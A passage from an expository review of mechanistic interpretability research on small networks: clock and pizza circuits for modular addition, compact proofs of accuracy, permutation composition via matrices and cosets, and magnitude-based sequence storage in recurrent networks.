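Numbers that are close together on one circle can be far apart on another. On Model A's circle with frequency 3, for example, 10 and 14 are 73° apart. In the template, the network chooses a few frequencies, uses neurons to pick out the approximate cosets that contain the answer on each circle, and adds up the results. The answer is the number that belongs to all of these cosets. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

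The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p. If each circle ruled out half of the remaining wrong answers, six would be enough for p = 59 and seven for p = 113. McCracken and colleagues derive a more careful estimate. They assume that the network picks m frequencies at random and gives each candidate the sum of its clock scores, so the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every other candidate by more than δm if

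m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For even odds of a margin of about 0.16m, this simplifies to m > ln p, where ln p is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, with p = 113, used five frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues report that the transformers in that study used three to eight. The derivation relies on approximations, and McCracken and colleagues call the result a heuristic.

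### How much the template explains

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies learned by transformers with moduli up to 4,013 and feed-forward networks with moduli up to 4,999. The number grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, whether the network used constant attention, ordinary attention or no attention. The exception was feed-forward networks with a single layer of neurons and no trainable embeddings, which learn every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding trainable embeddings or a second layer sharply reduces the number, and the team doesn't know why.

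They also tested whether neurons respond in waves by fitting waves to the neurons' pre-activations, replacing the pre-activations with the fitted values, and checking whether the network still answered every pair correctly. They did this for ten networks at each of many combinations of training settings, and for most combinations all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. A wave in a plus a wave in b was enough to fit the first layer, but fitting later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b.

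These findings about many networks are useful, but they support the template less directly than they seem to. The paper proves that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets. The definition counts any continuous stretch of the circle as an approximate coset, and any wave is positive over one such stretch, so every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, as the appendix states. The substantive finding is that the neurons respond in waves, which Nanda and colleagues had already seen in one network.

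The logarithm is also weak evidence about the network's internal steps. The derivation starts from the logits, so it applies to any method that produces clock scores on several circles and adds them up.

The evidence on exact cosets is mixed. With p = 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues take this as strong evidence that networks tend toward using the Chinese Remainder Theorem. With p = 91, which is 7 × 13, feed-forward networks showed no such preference across 100,000 training runs. The team also takes this as strong evidence, because it suggests that networks do the same thing whether or not the modulus has factors. Because the team's theory fits both results, it is hard to test with either.

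Work from 2026 has looked at the same question in other tasks. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), linear probes detected subgroups, such as 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the dial, more easily than random sets of the same size. This would be expected if networks used remainders, but some networks learned their task accurately even though the probes did little better than guessing. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) cautions more generally that seeing a network group its inputs into cosets doesn't establish which rule it uses to combine them. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) extends the remainder account to a related family of tasks and reports a multidimensional version of the theorem.

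McCracken and colleagues accept that very different clock and pizza circuits could compute the template's features. They compare the template to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the circuits themselves are the same. They look at the stage where clock and pizza should differ most, after the attention and before the ReLU. In a clock network, if attention has already added the angles, the neurons should receive a point on the circle at angle w(a + b), whereas in a pizza network they should receive the midpoint of the two inputs.

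The argument starts from what the team calls a simple neuron, whose pre-activation is

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ set which values of a and b the neuron responds to most strongly. Neurons with the same frequency can have different phases, and the paper's theorem describes the shape their pre-activations form together.

If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the pairs of inputs fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons preserve all four coordinates of the two inputs, so the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. One input sets the position around the ring and the other sets the position around the tube. On the 12-hour dial, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both fall at the centre of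 the disc but at different points on the torus.

A simple neuron adds a function of a to a function of b. The clock's circle needs cos(w(a + b)), which contains products of such functions, so no arrangement of simple neurons can produce it. The theorem therefore rules out the clock by assuming that neurons are simple, as the paper points out, and the case against the clock depends on whether neurons in trained networks actually are.

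Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the two models released by Zhong and colleagues. They took all the neurons with one frequency (17 in Model A and 21 in Model B) and reduced their pre-activations to principal components. In both models, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance. A perfect clock would also need only two components, so that figure doesn't distinguish the two explanations, but the positions of the points do. In Model B, as in Model A, the points fill a disc, and the neurons respond most when a and b are close together on the circle.

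Model B was the standard example of the clock algorithm. Surprisingly, its neurons receive what looks like the pizza algorithm's midpoint.

### Comparing architectures

The team then trained networks with four architectures: constant attention, ordinary attention, a feed-forward network that adds the two embeddings before passing them to the neurons, and one that keeps them side by side. According to two appendices, there were 703 networks of each architecture, which would make 2,812 in total, but the main text could be read as 703 altogether.

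For each neuron they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If a neuron's phases are equal, this peak is at a = b. In the networks that add embeddings, the peaks were almost always on that line. In both kinds of transformer they were concentrated near it, with some spread, and in the networks that keep embeddings side by side they were spread widely. The representations in those last networks form a torus. Zhong and colleagues had tried the same design and found that it had very high distance irrelevance and behaved quite unlike the one that adds embeddings. The torus may explain this, because it has no centre where different answers coincide.

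The team measured how far apart the architectures were using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They applied it to the neurons' peak positions and to the two scores that Zhong and colleagues had introduced. The values are best compared within a column:

| Architectures compared | Peak positions | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
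| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

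On every measure, the two kinds of transformer are closer to each other than to anything else. The gap in peak positions is tiny, and a caption in the main text gives an even lower figure, 0.024.

The paper's table labels the gap in gradient symmetricity, 0.775, a very strong difference, while the text beside it calls the distance small. The appendix also concludes that both kinds of transformer are far from vector addition, yet the main text describes them as nearly the same as the feed-forward network that adds embedding vectors. The two conclusions rest on different measurements. The transformers resemble vector addition in where their neurons peak, but not in how their logits respond to changes in the embeddings.

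### Whether the clock exists

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". This is convincing for the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, in which attention multiplies the inputs' coordinates and passes on the finished sum of angles. It is less convincing against the original account by Nanda and colleagues, who found the cosine and sine of w(a + b) in the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. In their network, attention did only part of the multiplying. These findings are compatible with a disc before the ReLU.

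Some of the multiplying seems to happen in attention. According to an appendix, some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention combine the simple form with a second term that depends on a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinear step. They also studied networks with two and three layers, using a method that identifies shapes by counting their holes. The first layer of the transformers usually contained a disc, but from the second layer onwards many had a circle, the shape expected from the clock algorithm.

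Model B's gradients are also hard to explain with the disc alone. If its neurons received only the sum of the two embeddings, its gradient symmetricity would be close to 100%, not 33%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute low scores to neurons with unequal phases, but the neurons they plotted from Model B form a disc, which requires nearly equal phases. The attention weights, which depend on the embeddings, are a more likely cause of the low score. The disc shows where the actual pairs of inputs end up, while the gradients measure what would happen if an embedding moved slightly, so learned attention could affect the gradients without changing the disc much.

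Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that Model B's logits must depend on a − b, as a pizza's do, because its neurons respond less when a and b are far apart on the circle. But the model's distance irrelevance is 0.85, which means that its correct logits depend very little on a − b. The neurons' weaker response can have little effect on the logits if their combined output largely cancels it. Yip and colleagues found something similar in a constant-attention network, where weak responses at double the frequency made a pizza's logits look like a clock's. Model B may well start with a pizza's disc and still produce logits close to a clock's.

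The claim about what occurs naturally also depends on the training settings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used smaller batches than Zhong and colleagues, trained on a larger share of the possible pairs, and set the penalty on large weights differently. Their large sample is therefore weak evidence about how often clocks appear under the original settings. For those settings, the direct evidence is one group of neurons in one released model.

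### One algorithm at which level

Whether Models A and B use the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Both models place numbers on several circles, score each candidate answer on every circle and add up the scores. At that level of detail they are the same, and McCracken and colleagues are right that feed-forward networks belong with them. Both also appear to give their neurons a disc of midpoints. They differ in how strongly attention responds to the inputs and in whether the final logits depend on a − b.

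In their appendix, McCracken and colleagues place the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the highest of Marr's three levels, which concerns the goal of a computation. If it belongs there, the theorem doesn't explain how the networks reach that goal, which is the question Zhong and colleagues asked.

A similar problem affects the later paper's unifying idea. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that every network they studied approximates one map from a torus to a circle, and that the architectures only divide the map into different stages. The torus is the set of all pairs of angles, and the map sends each pair to its sum. The map's formula is the pair of identities behind the clock algorithm. Any network that reads its inputs from circles and arranges its answers on a circle must approximate this map to be correct. Networks could still differ in their stages, and the discs and tori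 found there are real discoveries.

Having the same shape doesn't guarantee that two circuits use the same algorithm either. In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza circuits are equivalent representations because they have the same geometry and topology. The representations may be equivalent, but a network can still use the same disc in different ways, such as doubling the midpoint's angle or comparing the midpoint directly with each candidate's line.

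Researchers have not agreed on whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* describes the case as fully resolved, with networks converging on the same algorithm and geometry. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, cites clock and pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, but soon afterwards cites the work that unifies them.

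The unified account has at least led to a new kind of test. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses the map from torus to circle to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network answer wrongly. It predicted that the most efficient changes would target the frequencies the network uses, and experiments confirmed this. The result is good evidence that the circles matter, but it doesn't distinguish the two algorithms, because a network that added angles and one that averaged points would both be vulnerable at those frequencies.

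## Derivation and proof: what the nonlinear layer computes, and how networks multiply permutations

To find out what a network's neurons do with the disc of midpoints they receive, Zhong and colleagues ran the neurons at every angle of one circle and plotted the result. The plot shows what the neurons compute for that circle, but a list of every case is no shorter than the network's own calculation. A correct and complete explanation should let a researcher prove how well the network performs without trying every input.

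### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences gives its exact accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations but requires no understanding of how the network works. Average accuracy across 151 networks was 99.92%.

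The team proposes that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Attention grows about 3.4-fold each time a number rises by one. To test this explanation, they wrote programs that read a network's weights and calculate an accuracy the network is certain to reach. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the programs have to assume the values that would lower accuracy the most.

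One of these proofs uses only a small part of the explanation. Because of a mathematical property of networks with a single attention layer and no neurons, the program needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy in about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. Proofs that use the whole explanation need only about 2²¹ operations, but even the best of them guarantees 70% on average.

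An explanation therefore has to give a guarantee close to the true accuracy and also save a lot of work. A guarantee near 0% is vacuous because it would hold for any network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour the method because it measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. There is some evidence that it does. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues obtained tighter guarantees for networks whose attention matched the explanation more closely.

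### Neurons as strips under a curve

Yip and colleagues applied this test to the nonlinear layer of pizza networks with constant attention. Each neuron has an input phase, which is the midpoint direction it responds to most strongly, and an output phase, which sets the candidate answers it favours. In the network they studied most closely, each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, and the input phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

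A network with these two properties approximates an integral. If the midpoint is at angle θ and a neuron's input phase is φ, then

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2θ),

where φ runs over a full turn. ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) is the neuron's output and cos(2φ) is its output weight. The right-hand side is a coordinate of the doubled angle, which is what the pizza algorithm needs. A standard way to estimate an integral is to cut the area under the curve into thin strips and add up their areas. In the network, each neuron provides one strip.

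The identity is easy to derive. The neuron's output is positive only when φ is within a quarter turn of θ, so we can write φ = θ + u and let u run from −π/2 to π/2. The integral becomes

cos(2θ) ∫ cos(u) cos(2u) du − sin(2θ) ∫ cos(u) sin(2u) du.

The first integral is 2/3, and the second is zero because positive and negative values of u cancel. Using sin(2φ) as the output weight gives (2/3) sin(2θ), the other coordinate.

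Five evenly spaced neurons already do this fairly well. In the earlier example of 10 + 3 on a 12-hour dial, the midpoint is at 15°. Its distance from the centre only scales the result, so we can ignore it here.

| Input phase φ | Output ReLU(cos(15° − φ)) | Weight cos(2φ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.966 | 1 | 0.966 |
| 72° | 0.545 | −0.809 | −0.441 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
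| 288° | 0.052 | −0.809 | −0.042 |

The products add up to 0.483. Each strip is a fifth of a turn wide, or 1.257 radians, and multiplying the sum by this width gives an estimate of 0.607. The exact value is 0.577, so the error is about 5%. The other coordinate comes to 0.364 instead of 0.333. Together they give an angle of 31° instead of 30°, and the nearest hour is still 1. With 25 evenly spaced neurons, the error in the first coordinate would be under 0.5%.

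The neurons in a trained network are less evenly spaced. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied has 512 neurons and four frequencies, with p = 59. They compared the neurons' sum with the exact integral for every possible input and found that the largest errors were 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. Nine evenly spaced neurons would keep this error under 5%, while the network has over a hundred at frequency 12 alone.

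To turn this into a proof, the team had to bound the error without running the network on the inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within a strip the curve differs from its value at the neuron's phase by at most twice the distance from that phase. They added up these worst cases, with an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. The resulting bound holds for every input, and the work needed to compute it grows only with the number of neurons plus p, a total of 571 here. Brute force requires calculating 512 neuron outputs for each of 3,481 input pairs, or about 1.8 million in all.

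The bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. A bound of 100% would be no better than assuming that the layer outputs zero, so these bounds are not vacuous, but they are more than ten times larger than the actual errors. The proof assumes that the errors in all the strips have the same sign, and the team doesn't know an efficient way to calculate how much they cancel.

These bounds also cover only the absolute-value half of each ReLU, not the linear half. An appendix gives error bounds for the whole ReLU of between 0.34 and 0.55, compared with an error of 0.42 from assuming zero output. The bound is therefore vacuous at frequency 12 and only slightly useful at the other three frequencies. The proof also leaves out the biases and the direct connections around the layer, so it doesn't yet guarantee any of the network's answers. The small measured errors and the doubled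 phases are much stronger evidence for the integral than the bounds are.

The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Those 100 networks had 358 circles in total, 295 of which had actual errors that were all below 10%. For these circles, the median bound was 47% of the trivial one.

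### How unreliable neurons reach the right answer

The integral describes a large group of neurons acting together. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* starts from a single neuron and derives how much the neighbouring neurons correct it. Its networks have no attention. They add the two inputs and pass the sum to a layer of 512 neurons, with p = 23.

The derivation replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes the algebra manageable. To justify this, the researchers trained a network with ReLU and then swapped in other functions without retraining. The network kept 100% accuracy with |x|, x² and x⁴. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. The network therefore relies on the part of ReLU that gives x and −x the same value, which is |x|/2. This fits the integral account, in which the linear half, x/2, adds up to zero.

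With squaring, a neuron whose phase is φ adds an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc − 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) − 4φ)]

to the logit of candidate c. Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and can easily favour a wrong one. If a group of neurons has evenly spread phases, these two terms cancel and the first remains. The paper compares this to a majority vote.

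The factor in front does not cancel. It is the square of the factor that weakens the pizza algorithm when the inputs are nearly opposite, and it still affects the total after the network adds up all 11 frequencies. In that total, the right answer has a peak of height p/2, and the candidates 2a and 2b each have one of height p/4. For 3 + 10 with p = 23, the logits are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer, 13, to 4.75 for both 6 and 20, and to −1 for the other twenty candidates. Larger weights widen these gaps, so training can make the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily small.

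The proof assumes an idealised network, with equal numbers of equally strong neurons at every frequency and perfectly balanced phases. The trained networks come close to this, but the transformers in earlier sections use only a few of the available frequencies, so their wrong answers would not reduce to two clean peaks.

### Composing permutations with matrices

Permutations were a useful next test after modular addition because, unlike addition, they can give different results in a different order. A permutation is a rearrangement, and three objects in places 1, 2 and 3 have six, including the one that leaves everything where it is. Composing two permutations means doing one after the other. If we swap the objects in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3, the object that began in place 1 ends in place 3. In the reverse order, it ends in place 2. Composing any two of the six gives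 one of the six, which is part of what makes them a group.

A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their composition. For three objects, we can put the places at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, given by a 2 × 2 matrix. A simpler representation uses single numbers, with 1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number.

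Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose permutations by multiplying such matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix of a, the score of a candidate c is

trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For three objects the right answer scores 2, the three candidates that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the two that differ by a rotation score −1. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

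They trained a network with one layer of 128 ReLU neurons to compose the 120 permutations of five objects. The main representation the network appeared to use has 4 × 4 matrices. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of the entries of those matrices and the number that marks each permutation as even or odd. The trace scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. They also tested the network by removing directions from the neurons' outputs. Removing the directions that carry the matrix of the composed permutation raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the directions for the separate inputs had no effect.

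As with the clock algorithm, the explanation lacked the multiplication step. Chughtai and colleagues showed how ReLU neurons could multiply the single numbers 1 and −1, but not how they could multiply 4 × 4 matrices. The matrix of the composed permutation explained only 11.3% of the variance in the relevant neurons' outputs, while the matrices of the input permutations explained 77%. The remaining 12% was unexplained, apart from a conjecture that it was a by-product of the multiplication.

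### Composing permutations with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the even-or-odd case. They noticed in a histogram that one neuron's pre-activations took only a few distinct values. The same was true of almost every neuron, and the values corresponded to cosets.

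Of the six permutations of three objects, two leave the object in place 3 where it is. They form a subgroup, because composing them always gives one of the same two. The subgroup's cosets divide the six permutations into three pairs, according to where they send the object in place 3. Because the order of composition matters, the subgroup also has a second kind of coset, which groups the permutations by which object they bring to place 3.

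A neuron can combine the two kinds. Suppose that permutation b acts first and then a. Let m be the place where b sends the object in place 1, and let n be the place from which a moves an object to place 3. The object in place 1 ends in place 3 exactly when m = n. A neuron can compute ReLU(m − n), and a partner can compute ReLU(n − m) to cover the case where m is less than n. If m and n are equal, both outputs are zero. Otherwise one neuron fires and lowers the logits of all the candidates that send place 1 to place 3.

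In the example above, b swaps places 1 and 2, and a swaps places 2 and 3. Both m and n are 2, so neither neuron fires. If we ask instead whether the object in place 1 ends where it started, m is still 2 but n is 1. One neuron fires and lowers the logits of the candidates that leave that object in place. With neurons for all nine combinations of start and end, the correct permutation is the only candidate whose logit never goes down. Five objects require 25 combinations. The networks also used other subgroups in a similar way.

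This account predicts nearly the same logits as matrix multiplication. With three objects, the correct permutation sends all 3 to the right place, one that differs by a swap sends 1, and one that differs by a rotation sends 0. Subtracting 1 from each count gives 2, 0 and −1, which are exactly the traces. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces, so the match between logits and traces does not show that a network multiplies matrices.

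They then altered 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects, in ways whose effects the coset account predicts. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, because m − n and n − m detect a difference equally well. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the loss, as we should expect if pairs of neurons approximate |m − n|. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this result.

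### The structure that both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but not how the neurons work together. In the triangle example, every 2 × 2 matrix in the representation moves the triangle's corners onto one another, so the network can track where the corners go instead of multiplying the matrices.

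To do this with single numbers, the network projects the corners onto a line. If the line is parallel to one side of the triangle, they fall at −1, 0 and 1 in suitable units. These numbers can label the three places, so a neuron can compare them as it compared m and n. All permutations that send a particular corner to the same place produce the same number, which is why the neurons are constant on cosets. The numbers also come from the representation's matrices, which is why Chughtai and colleagues found the matrices' entries in the embeddings. For four objects, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and Wu and colleagues plotted one directly from a trained network's weights. For five, it becomes a set of five points in four dimensions, all the same distance apart.

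The new finding is that all the neurons in such a circuit use the same line. Under the coset account, each neuron could number the cosets differently, and many numberings would work badly. With a shared line, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so the network treats every pair of inputs alike.

The corners also explain an earlier result. Permutations of five objects have two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one much more often than the other. The more common one moves a set of five points, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. The smallest set for the rarer one has ten points, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 of the 128 available neurons.

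### Comparing the accounts by their bounds

Wu and colleagues turned their own account and the coset account into proofs of accuracy. For their own account, they built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because it treats every pair of inputs alike, checking one pair verifies all 14,400. They then calculated how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by more than that distance in the idealised network, the real network must also be correct.

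They tested this on 100 networks trained to multiply permutations of five objects. Brute force gave 100% accuracy in an average of 2.20 seconds. The coset proof guaranteed 0% for every network. The proof based on the new account guaranteed 50.4% on average in 0.75 seconds, and its speed advantage over brute force should grow with larger groups.

The average is misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The team examined the failures and found that many of these networks did work differently. In some, the neurons did not share a line, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. In others, neurons for some combinations of points were missing. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum the way pizza networks approximate an integral. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the average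 guarantee was 91.7%. That figure may slightly overstate how well the account works, since the team identified the problems by studying the networks on which it had failed.

The coset account's 0% guarantee is weaker evidence against it than it appears. The account correctly observed that neurons were constant on cosets, which was true of some neurons in all 100 networks. But a proof has to assume the worst wherever an explanation is incomplete, and the coset account barely specifies how the numbering varies between neurons. The guarantee also depends on how researchers turn an informal explanation into a proof, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily harsh. So although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a vacuous one may only mean that nobody has found a good proof.

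Interventions have the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The original interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to confirm it.

### Why the proofs stay small

All of these proofs concern networks with a single layer of attention, a single layer of neurons, or one of each. Larger networks are difficult partly because a proof must allow for small unexplained errors adding up. In the largest-of-four task, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying several weight matrices separately before multiplying them. Each simplification was nearly accurate, but the worst possible combination of their errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the guarantee became trivial. The real errors look like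 noise and mostly don't build up, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

Another obstacle is that researchers have had to devise a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activations in many layers as combinations of shared features. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for individual layers of neurons but a vacuous bound for the whole model. The proof treats each neuron as if it responded to one feature at a time, but the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a typical neuron's input. A modified crosscoder doubled that share and reconstructed the activations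 almost as accurately.

Other recent work proves narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about where a transformer's attention goes for all inputs within a set distance of one example. These guarantees apply only near particular inputs, so a network could satisfy them while using a different algorithm elsewhere.

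## Learned edits to hidden states: sequences stored by magnitude in recurrent networks

Researchers have disagreed about how networks add numbers and compose permutations, but they could usually read the disputed quantities from weighted sums of the activations. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found recurrent networks for which this doesn't work. The networks memorise a short sequence and repeat it almost perfectly, yet a linear probe can recover the sequence from their hidden state only 1% of the time. After two linear explanations failed, the team found a nonlinear one that fitted, which they call an onion representation. The hidden state is a sum of token vectors, and the size of each vector, not its direction, marks the token's position.

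### The repeat task

The network reads one to nine tokens, chosen at random from a set of 30, and then a marker that means "start repeating". It must output the same tokens in the same order. Each token it outputs becomes its next input, which is called autoregressive decoding. This feedback affected how the networks stored the sequence.

Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that control how much of each input enters the hidden state. At every step a GRU computes a candidate vector u from the current input and the old state, and then blends the two:

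new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × u

At every step, the network computes an update gate z, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each channel (entry) of the hidden state. A channel with z = 0 keeps its old value, and a channel with z = 1 takes the new one.

When the start marker arrives, the hidden state is the network's only record of the sequence. This makes it a good place to intervene.

The team trained five networks at each hidden-state size, from 48 to 1,024 channels, on a million sequences and tested them on 5,000 new ones. The 48-channel networks repeated 95% of the new sequences without a mistake, the 64-channel networks 97%, and the larger networks almost all.

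### Two linear hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis was that the network stores each position's token in its own linear subspace. These subspaces need not line up with individual channels, so the team used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the hidden state that, if the hypothesis is right, gives each position its own coordinates. The team's version also learned which coordinates belong to which position, and it could leave some unassigned in case the network used them for something else, such as the length of the sequence. The network's weights stayed fixed.

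Interchange interventions then test the result. Suppose the network reads x, d, y, c in one run and b, r, a, s in another. If the method has found the coordinates for positions 1 and 3, copying their values from the second run into the first should make the network output b, d, a, c.

This worked every time at size 1,024 and 91% of the time at size 512. At size 256 it worked only 18% of the time, and at sizes 48 and 64 it never did.

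Csordás and colleagues next considered pairs of neighbouring tokens. With feedback, a network that has just output b could look for the stored pair beginning with b and output the other half, though it would need some further mechanism if b occurred twice in the sequence. Swapping pairs worked 97% of the time at size 256 and 54% at size 128, but only 1% at the two smallest sizes.

The search itself could have been at fault, since it might not work on such small hidden states. To check this, the team trained more networks without feedback, which receive only a blank token at each step of the output phase. At size 64, these networks also repeated the sequences perfectly, and swapping pairs in them worked 95% of the time, so the search can find subspaces in a 64-channel state when they exist. The check is less informative about size 48, where the pair swap worked only 18% of the time and the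 networks without feedback performed poorly on the task itself.

### A sequence in layers

The team then looked at the update gates. In a network of size 1,024, different groups of channels closed abruptly at different points in the sequence, and each group kept information about the position at which it closed. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together.

A gate that closes gradually stores tokens at different strengths. If the gate is 0.5 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, the tokens' candidate vectors end up in the same channels of the hidden state, with weights of about 0.45, 0.10 and 0.01. The first weight is a little below 0.5 because each later step slightly shrinks what is already there.

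A network can still separate them. Suppose there are three tokens, b = (1, 0), d = (0, 1) and a = (−1, 0), and that the scales for the three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence b, d, a gives the state

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (0.99, 0.1).

To decode it, the network finds the token whose direction best matches the state, outputs that token, subtracts it at the right scale and repeats the process on the remainder:

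| State | Best match | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.1) | b | 1 × b = (1, 0) |
| (−0.01, 0.1) | d | 0.1 × d = (0, 0.1) |
| (−0.01, 0) | a | 0.01 × a = (−0.01, 0) |

The subtraction is easy because the network receives each token it outputs as its next input, which identifies what to remove. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that works this way, with each scale 0.4 times the one before. At that ratio, the scales of all the later tokens add up to at most two thirds of the first token's scale, so the first token dominates. The start marker flips the sign of the scale, so the operation that added tokens to the state then removes them. The team trained only the token vectors and the output layer, and all five copies of the model repeated the test sequences perfectly. This shows that the method works, but not that trained GRUs use it.

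To test that, the team edited the GRUs' hidden states. In the small example, we can replace the second token, d, with a by adding 0.1 × (a − d) = (−0.1, −0.1) to the state, which becomes (0.89, 0). Decoding the new state first gives b and leaves (−0.11, 0). The second step gives a and leaves (−0.01, 0), and the third gives a again, so the sequence is now b, a, a.

In a real network the vectors and scales are unknown, so the edit has to learn them. Csordás and colleagues trained one vector for each of the 30 tokens and a formula for the scale at position j:

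scale = gγʲ + βj + k

The four numbers g, γ, β and k can differ from channel to channel. The edit adds the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by this scale. The table compares its success rate with those of the two subspace swaps:

| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
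| Token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

As a control, the team fixed γ and β at 1, so that the edit could not learn how the scale changes with position. Its success rate fell to 21%. The scale still increased by 1 at each position, so the drop shows that the learned pattern of scales matters, not just that the scale varies.

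### Why the probes failed

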